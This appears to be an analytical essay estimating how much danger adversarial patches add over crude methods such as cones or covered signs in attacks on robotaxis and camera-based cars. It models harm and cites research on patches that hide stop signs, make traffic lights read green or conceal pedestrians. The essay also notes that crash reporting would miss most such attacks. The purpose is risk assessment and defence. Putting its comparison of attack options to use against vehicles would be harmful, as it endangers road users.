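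At least three Waymos directly hindered emergency services, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. The cars held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters going to two fires, including the substation fire that caused the power cut. The true number may be higher. SFMTA, the city's transport agency, told the state regulator that San Francisco's records can't fully show how the cars affected the emergency response.

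SFCTA also mistakes stoppages for cars when it writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. Waymo reported 1,593 stoppages among 829 cars. SFCTA's count of at least 63 manual retrievals agrees better with the company's data. It is just under 4% of the stoppages, and Waymo had reported that the car drove on by itself in over 96% of stoppages. San Francisco's emergency crews handled at least two of the retrievals.

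Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the citywide gridlock mainly to the size of the power cut and the number of dead traffic lights. That is plausible, since human drivers also block junctions when the lights fail. But an officer can usually wave a human driver out of an ambulance's way, while a robotaxi that is waiting for an answer may need a phone call or someone to move it in person.

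#### More staff or fewer questions

ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* describes a later hearing where officials watched video of fire trucks and buses stuck behind Waymos. Missy Cummings, the engineer who had worried about McAfee's tape experiment, wants the federal government to regulate remote assistance and require backup staff for catastrophes. Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that regulators should now demand proof that the cars can handle an earthquake. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it was writing standards for remote drivers.

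Backup staff would raise $\mu$ in the formula, but most of them would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. Sending fewer requests lowers $\lambda$, which also shortens the queue. Waymo says its confirmation checks date from its early deployment, when it had fewer cars, so some of the checks may no longer be worth the wait. But a car that sends fewer requests may sometimes go when a person would have told it to stay.

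When San Francisco can predict a large gathering, it keeps robotaxis away by closing the area to them on the map, GSMinfo reports. It can't do this for an unexpected fire.

### One person with cones compared with a power cut

Between noon and 11 pm on the day of the power cut, Waymo's cars averaged about 145 stoppages an hour. At that rate, there were 30 stoppages in less than 13 minutes, as many as the attacks Waymo attributes to the Denver man over about two and a half months. Each stoppage lasted at least two minutes, so the cars stood still for at least 53 hours in total. If the Denver man held each car for ten minutes, his attacks would add up to five hours.

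The difference arises because one person has to find each car, go to it and usually stay there, whereas the power cut disrupted hundreds of cars at once. A single blocked car also occupies at most one remote agent, so it doesn't keep the rest of the fleet waiting. Even if all 50 cars in the dead-end prank had needed help at the same time, 70 agents would have been enough to give each car its own, provided that no other city needed them.

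The worst harm doesn't depend on numbers in the same way, since one badly placed car can delay an ambulance. Three known cases of obstruction among 1,593 stoppages is about one in 530. If cars stopped by cones obstructed emergency crews equally often, there would be about a 5% chance that at least one of 30 incidents did so. This is a rough guide, because crews had more calls than usual during the power cut and a cone may hold a car for longer. A person with cones can also choose where to stop a car, whereas a power cut stalls cars wherever they happen to be. The activists of 2023 tried to avoid bus stops and the middle of intersections, but someone less careful could do much more harm with the same cone.

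## Estimating what an adversarial patch adds

A patch that only stalled a robotaxi would add almost nothing to the danger, since a traffic cone can do the same. For other aims the answer is less obvious, and a rough calculation helps. The expected harm from an attack is

$$H = N\,s\,h$$

where $N$ is the number of vehicles exposed to it, $s$ is the chance that it causes the intended error in each one, and $h$ is the average harm per error. For a given aim, the marginal danger of a patch is the amount by which it exceeds the best crude means:

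$$\Delta=\max\big(0,\;H_{\text{patch}}-H_{\text{crude}}\big)$$

The result can't fall below zero, because an attacker who finds that the patch does worse can go back to the crude means.

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) uses a similar calculation for companies deciding whether to harden their models. It multiplies the cost of an attack by the probability that one happens. The formula for $H$ leaves out that probability and assumes that somebody attacks, which matters if patches attract new attackers. If someone uses stickers instead of covering a sign, only the difference in harm counts, but if they would never have covered a sign, all the harm from the stickers is new. There is no good estimate of how many people would put up stickers but never cover a sign, so the examples below compare the options of one attacker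 with a fixed aim.

### Hiding a stop sign from cameras

Suppose that an attacker wants cars to drive through a stop sign. The assumptions are invented, apart from the patch's success rate:

- Each day, 100 cars pass that rely on a camera to detect the sign. They have no stored map, and no driver corrects the error.
- An opaque cover hides the sign from all of them and stays up for one day.
- A patch hides the sign from 6.67% of them, the share of combinations that worked when Wang and colleagues tested patches on production cars.
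- A missed sign does the same harm whichever method caused it.

The cover causes 100 missed signs. The patch causes 6.67 a day, so it needs 15 days to mislead as many cars:

$$\frac{d_{\text{patch}}}{d_{\text{cover}}}=\frac{s_{\text{cover}}}{s_{\text{patch}}}=\frac{1}{0.0667}\approx 15$$

Here $d$ is the number of days each one stays up. If the patch lasts 30 days, it causes 200 missed signs, and its marginal danger is the harm from the extra 100. If it lasts 10 days, it causes 67, and its marginal danger is zero.

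The figure of 15 is shaky because 6.67% is a share of test combinations, not of cars on the road. Eighteen of the 30 combinations tested speed limit signs. For stop signs alone, two of 12 worked, which reduces the ratio to six. An attacker could also choose one of the two successful patterns, each of which hid the stop sign from one of the two cars that could read it. That would bring the ratio down to two, but two cars are far too few to represent traffic.

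It is unclear whether a patch could last six or 15 times as long as a cover. *The Outline of Deception* (2025), a paper on a new kind of sign patch, calls keeping a patch in place for long without detection a significant challenge, partly because the most effective patches often hide the sign's main content. But the Utah survey suggests that ordinary damage can go unrepaired for a long time, so stickers that pass for graffiti on a quiet road might well last 15 days. On a Welsh trunk road, crews would deal with them within 24 hours of finding them.

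#### An attacker who has tested the patch

An attacker with access to the target model of car could try several patterns and keep one that works. Each of the two successful patterns in Wang's tests worked in all three runs. A pattern that always works on the target model needs to stay up no longer than a cover. But three runs are weak evidence that a pattern always works. One that works 37% of the time would still succeed three times in a row about one time in 20, and it would need to stay up 2.7 times as long as a cover.

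Testing on one model also says little about the others. If the model makes up a share $m$ of the cars that rely on cameras, and the patch fools no other model, the ratio becomes

$$\frac{d_{\text{patch}}}{d_{\text{cover}}}=\frac{1}{m\,s}$$

If the model makes up 5% of these cars, even a perfect patch would need 20 days, longer than the untested patch in the first example. The ratio falls to one if the attacker cares only about that model, or if every car is the same model. A robotaxi fleet comes closest to the second case, but its cars have a stored map as a backup.

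#### Counting the human drivers

A covered sign also endangers human drivers. Suppose another 900 cars with human drivers pass each day, and one driver in ten fails to stop when no sign is visible. The cover then causes 190 missed stops a day. Human drivers can still read a stickered sign, so the patch causes the same 6.67 missed stops a day as before and would have to stay up for 28.5 days to match one day of the cover. A tested patch that fooled all 100 camera-dependent cars would need almost two days.

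An attacker who wants only driverless cars to fail may see crashes among human drivers as a drawback, but those crashes still hurt people, so they count as harm. The cover's advantage is probably large for now, but it will shrink as more cars rely on cameras and fewer drivers read signs themselves.

### What people have done in public

Nearly all the documented interference with robotaxis has caused stalls. One exception comes from Arizona, where Jason Carr, an online video maker, stopped Waymos by wearing a T-shirt with a stop sign printed on it. CarExpert describes a car that stopped completely when he stood near the edge of the road, then drove on when he walked away or hid the shirt. Some commenters thought the car had just detected a pedestrian, so he put the shirt back on and stood on footpaths instead. If he stayed in the same spot when he hid the shirt, the car's departure is fairly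 good evidence that it had stopped for the printed sign. According to Carscoops, Carr suggested that the car might have mistaken him for a construction worker holding a stop sign, and a car should stop for one.

The table lists this case beside the main ones from earlier sections.

| Case | Aim | Means | Outcome | Reported harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cone campaign, San Francisco, 2023 | Protest against robotaxis | Cones on hoods | Stalls | Short delays |
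| Waymo at a traffic light, San Francisco, February 2024 | Unknown | Covering sensors | Stall | Two passengers trapped for some minutes |
| Chinatown, San Francisco, February 2024 | Unclear | Crowd and fireworks | Stall, then fire | One car destroyed |
| Carr's T-shirt, Arizona | Online video | Stop sign on a shirt | Reaction to something unreal | None |
| Two men in front of a Waymo, San Francisco | Harassing the passenger | Standing in the road | Stall | Passenger trapped |
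| Los Angeles, June 2025 | Protest against immigration raids | Fire | Cars destroyed | At least five cars lost, service suspended |
| Denver, autumn 2026 | Unknown | Cones, a parked car and eggs | Stalls | Cleaning costs |
| Speed limit signs, Wales, 2023 to 2024 | Protest against a lower limit | Paint, theft and breakage | No reported effect on cars' cameras | Repair costs |
| Emission-zone cameras, London, 2023 | Protest against a charge | Cutting, theft, covering and a bomb | Cameras stopped recording | Repair costs, damage to a car and a home |
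| McAfee's test, published in 2020 | Research | Tape on a speed limit sign | Misreading | None |

Crude interference in public has therefore made cars stall or react to something unreal, which are two of the four possible outcomes. The table contains no public case in which it made a car miss or misread a real sign, since McAfee's tape was part of a test.

None of these cases involved a computed pattern. The two men in 404 Media's report needed no equipment, so $s$ was already close to one.

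### What protesters' choices can and can't tell us

Several security researchers argue that attackers in general prefer simple methods. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) cites "abundant real-world evidence" that attackers prefer them against systems that use machine learning. (A gradient shows which small changes to a picture will most affect a model's output.) The paper asks researchers to consider the attacker's costs when they describe a threat. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), which draws on evaluations of deployed systems, finds that attackers have methods besides computed inputs.

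Raff and colleagues looked for malicious attacks outside the laboratory, mostly in a list of case studies from the research organization MITRE. They discuss eight examples and find that many supposedly real-world cases involved no malice or took place in purely academic settings. One example was a printed patch on a hat, meant to defeat face recognition. It worked much less well on other recognition models, and a strange sticker on the forehead attracts the attention the wearer wants to avoid. Stickers on a sign also work less well on cars they weren't designed for, but they may attract less attention.

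The protests are weaker evidence about the danger of adversarial patches than they appear, because protesters against robotaxis want people to see a stalled car. A stickered stop sign that causes an occasional error would be useless to them even if it worked perfectly, so they would prefer cones whether or not patches are dangerous. Similarly, the nearly one thousand reports of damage to and theft of London cameras are good evidence of how people disable cameras they object to, but not of how someone would try to cause a crash without getting caught, and a larger sample of protesters wouldn't change that.

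People who break into computer networks are a better comparison, because they usually want to stay hidden. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on software that detects such intrusions, cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the point that there is no concrete evidence that a real attacker has ever used gradients to evade detection. So even attackers with a strong reason to hide appear to have managed without gradients. But the paper also says that network data is tightly constrained, which makes computed attacks harder there. Someone altering a sign has more freedom.

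Raff and colleagues still rate attacks that fool a trained model without inside knowledge of it as "realistic", with a low likelihood and a cost that ranges from low to high. Their rating assumes that an attacker can send the model many inputs and see its outputs, as with an online service. A car's sign reader can't be queried that way, but an attacker could rent a car and test printed signs on it, which would be slow and expensive.

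*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* reports on a survey of 271 people who work with AI in industry. According to the paper, all six of the most studied types of attack could apply to systems in use, but researchers often assume that attackers have information they would seldom have in practice.

The low use of patches so far is thus only modest reassurance about people planning a hidden crash. Such people are presumably rare, and they can still use the crude options, so only those who want human drivers unaffected would have much reason to prefer a patch.

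### Where crude substitutes are weaker

A cover hides a sign almost perfectly, but it can't make a camera detect something specific. $H_{\text{crude}}$ may therefore be lower for appearing attacks and misreadings, which leaves more for a patch to add.

In appearing attacks on production cars, a real sign in the wrong place worked at least as well as the disguised posters made by Ma and colleagues, so the poster has no advantage in $s$. The poster could still stay up longer if drivers quickly reported a misplaced stop sign. But the sign could also stay up longer than the poster, because people may assume a normal-looking sign belongs there and find the poster odd.

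Carr's shirt is a useful comparison for the more elaborate experiment in *Dynamic Deception* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026), which disguised a stop-sign pattern as a red camellia and put it on the shirts of simulated pedestrians. The team computed the pattern on YOLO v5, then tested it in a driving simulator on a different system, Transfuser++. When they put the flower on a signpost, the car stopped much as it did for a normal stop sign. On one pedestrian's shirt, the flower was too small and failed in all ten runs. The team then split it between two pedestrians, one slightly behind the other, so that the halves lined up from the car's viewpoint. The split flower failed when the pair stood still, but it stopped the car in up to 50% of runs when they walked at about the car's speed.

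In a simulator, two people keeping pace with a slow car, each with half of an adversarial flower patch, did worse than one man in a plain stop-sign shirt seems to have done in Arizona. The comparison is loose because the systems were different. But even a much better patch would add little danger if the aim were to stop the car, since either pedestrian could do that by stepping off the kerb.

Hiding a person by crude means is harder. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) reports a test in which a person faced a camera with a patterned sheet of A4 paper attached to their chest. The detector missed the person when they wore the printed pattern but detected them reliably when they wore a blank sheet. The test was better controlled than most of the sign studies because the blank sheet ruled out the paper itself as the cause. But the paper's claim of "strong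 practical effectiveness" goes too far, because the test used one research detector at close range, and a robotaxi also has lidar and radar. The person wearing the patch would also be the one in danger, so there are few plausible attackers.

Traffic lights seem to me the most worrying target. In *Fool the Stoplight*, Pavlitska, Robb and colleagues (2025) placed printed patches under traffic lights and made detectors label a red light as green. They demonstrated attacks in a laboratory, on a mobile roadworks light, and on fixed lights in a test area. Covering a traffic light only makes it look dark, and Waymo's software treats a dark light as a four-way stop. If no crude method can make a car read red as green without also misleading human drivers, $H_{\text{crude}}$ is close to zero for an attacker who wants only the cars to err, and the patch's whole effect counts as marginal danger.

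A robotaxi's usual backups would help less with a traffic light than with a stop sign, because its stored map shows where the light is but not its current colour, and lidar can't detect colour. The car could still brake for crossing traffic that it detects. The experiments attacked detectors rather than production cars, so the value of $s$ on a real car is unknown. Stop-sign patterns that worked on research models mostly failed on cars, so assuming a high value would be a mistake.

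Some patches could also be selective. *SwitchPatch* (2025) describes patterns whose effect changes with nearby conditions, such as the lighting. In one example, a detector labels a stop sign as "No Passing" only when a traffic cone is next to it. A cover affects every car that passes, but such a pattern could leave most of them unaffected. That lowers $N$, but it might increase the number of days before anyone notices a problem. If the trigger is a cone, though, the attacker has to send somebody or come back to place it, which carries some of the same risk as the crude methods.

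### Copying one design

A patch takes expertise to compute but very little to print again. If the design costs $F$ and each copy costs $c$ to make and put up, $k$ copies cost

$$\frac{F}{k}+c$$

each. With enough copies, the cost of the design hardly matters. A fleet of identical cars makes this more attractive, because a pattern that fools one should fool the others under similar conditions.

Crude methods are just as easy to copy, however, and need no design work. Someone still has to visit every sign, whether to apply a sticker or a bag. Digital screens would be an exception. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) considers patches on billboards and bus shelters, including digital displays that an attacker has taken over, and tests whether they carry over from one driving model to another. An attacker who controlled many screens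 could show the same pattern on all of them at once. But the attacker could also show an ordinary stop sign on those screens, so the patch's only advantage would be its disguise.

More copies also give people more chances to find one. If each copy has a 1% chance per day of being recognized, there is a 39% chance that somebody recognizes at least one of 50 on the first day. That discovery could protect every car in the fleet. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a defender has a large advantage when the attacker has to move first, because the defender can collect examples of a fixed attack and train a new model on them. Raff and colleagues recommend regular retraining because a pattern tested on this quarter's software may fail on the next version, and the attacker can't know beforehand. Retraining doesn't let a camera read a sign with a bag over it, although a map can help.

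### Whether anyone would record a patch

The absence of known cases would be stronger evidence if an existing system were likely to reveal them. In the United States, the main candidate is a 2021 federal order requiring companies to report certain crashes. It covers driverless cars and Level 2 driver assistance, in which the car controls both steering and speed while a person supervises. According to *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, a summary by the law firm Sidley, a revision in force since June 2025 kept the basic requirements but considerably loosened some of them.

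In a notice published in 2026, NHTSA states that companies must report some crashes within five days and other crashes of driverless vehicles every month. The duty is specific to crashes. A car that runs a stickered stop sign and hits nothing therefore leaves no trace in this system. Suppose that a patch makes 100 cars miss a stop sign and that one miss in 500 causes a crash. The chance of no crash at all is

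$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{500}\right)^{100}\approx 82\%$$

so an attack that worked a hundred times would usually produce nothing to report. The rate of one in 500 is invented, but the true rate is probably low at a quiet junction.

A crash might not lead to a report either. PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes* lists the conditions for a report, including that the automated system was on during the 30 seconds before the crash and that the crash had a serious result, such as a death, a trip to hospital or an inflated airbag. The order would presumably not cover a car that only displays speed limits to its driver, with no automated steering in use. Researchers have most often tested sign patches on cars of this kind.

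Even when a crash is reported, a patch will go unnoticed unless someone examines the sign. NHTSA says that under earlier versions of the order, companies sometimes misreported which type of automation a car had. Companies that make such mistakes could easily overlook a few stickers on a sign. Ordinary driving errors also make tampering harder to recognize. In Phoenix, roadworks signs confused a Waymo so badly that it drove in the wrong lane and ran a red light, according to heise's *Wrong-way driver*. No attacker was involved, but a bystander would have seen much the same thing if somebody had tampered with the signs.

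Databases based on news reports have a different bias, toward incidents that get publicity. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents that includes Carr's T-shirt. *Waymo Robotaxis Tricked by Stop Sign T-Shirt in Arizona* (OECD, 2024) classifies the case as a hazard because it could plausibly have led to harm but did not. The monitor can therefore record a crude appearing attack that hurt nobody, which the federal order would miss. But Carr published a video of what he did, which a saboteur wouldn't do. Even when stalled cars blocked lanes in plain view, San Francisco's county transportation authority was learning of them through news reports and social media, a spokesperson told Fortune (2023).

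If an adversarial patch caused several crashes at one junction, police or residents would probably look at the sign, so any undiscovered patches have most likely done little damage or none. However, a patch could still have caused a single crash that investigators blamed on an inattentive driver.

Robotaxi companies could search for patches more directly. Their cars pass the same signs many times, and a stored map lists the signs that the cameras should detect. If cameras across a fleet suddenly began to miss one stop sign in daylight, the company could send someone to check whether the cause was a patch, a bag, a branch or a fallen post. Published counts of each cause would provide data on $N$ and $d$, for which the examples above use invented values.
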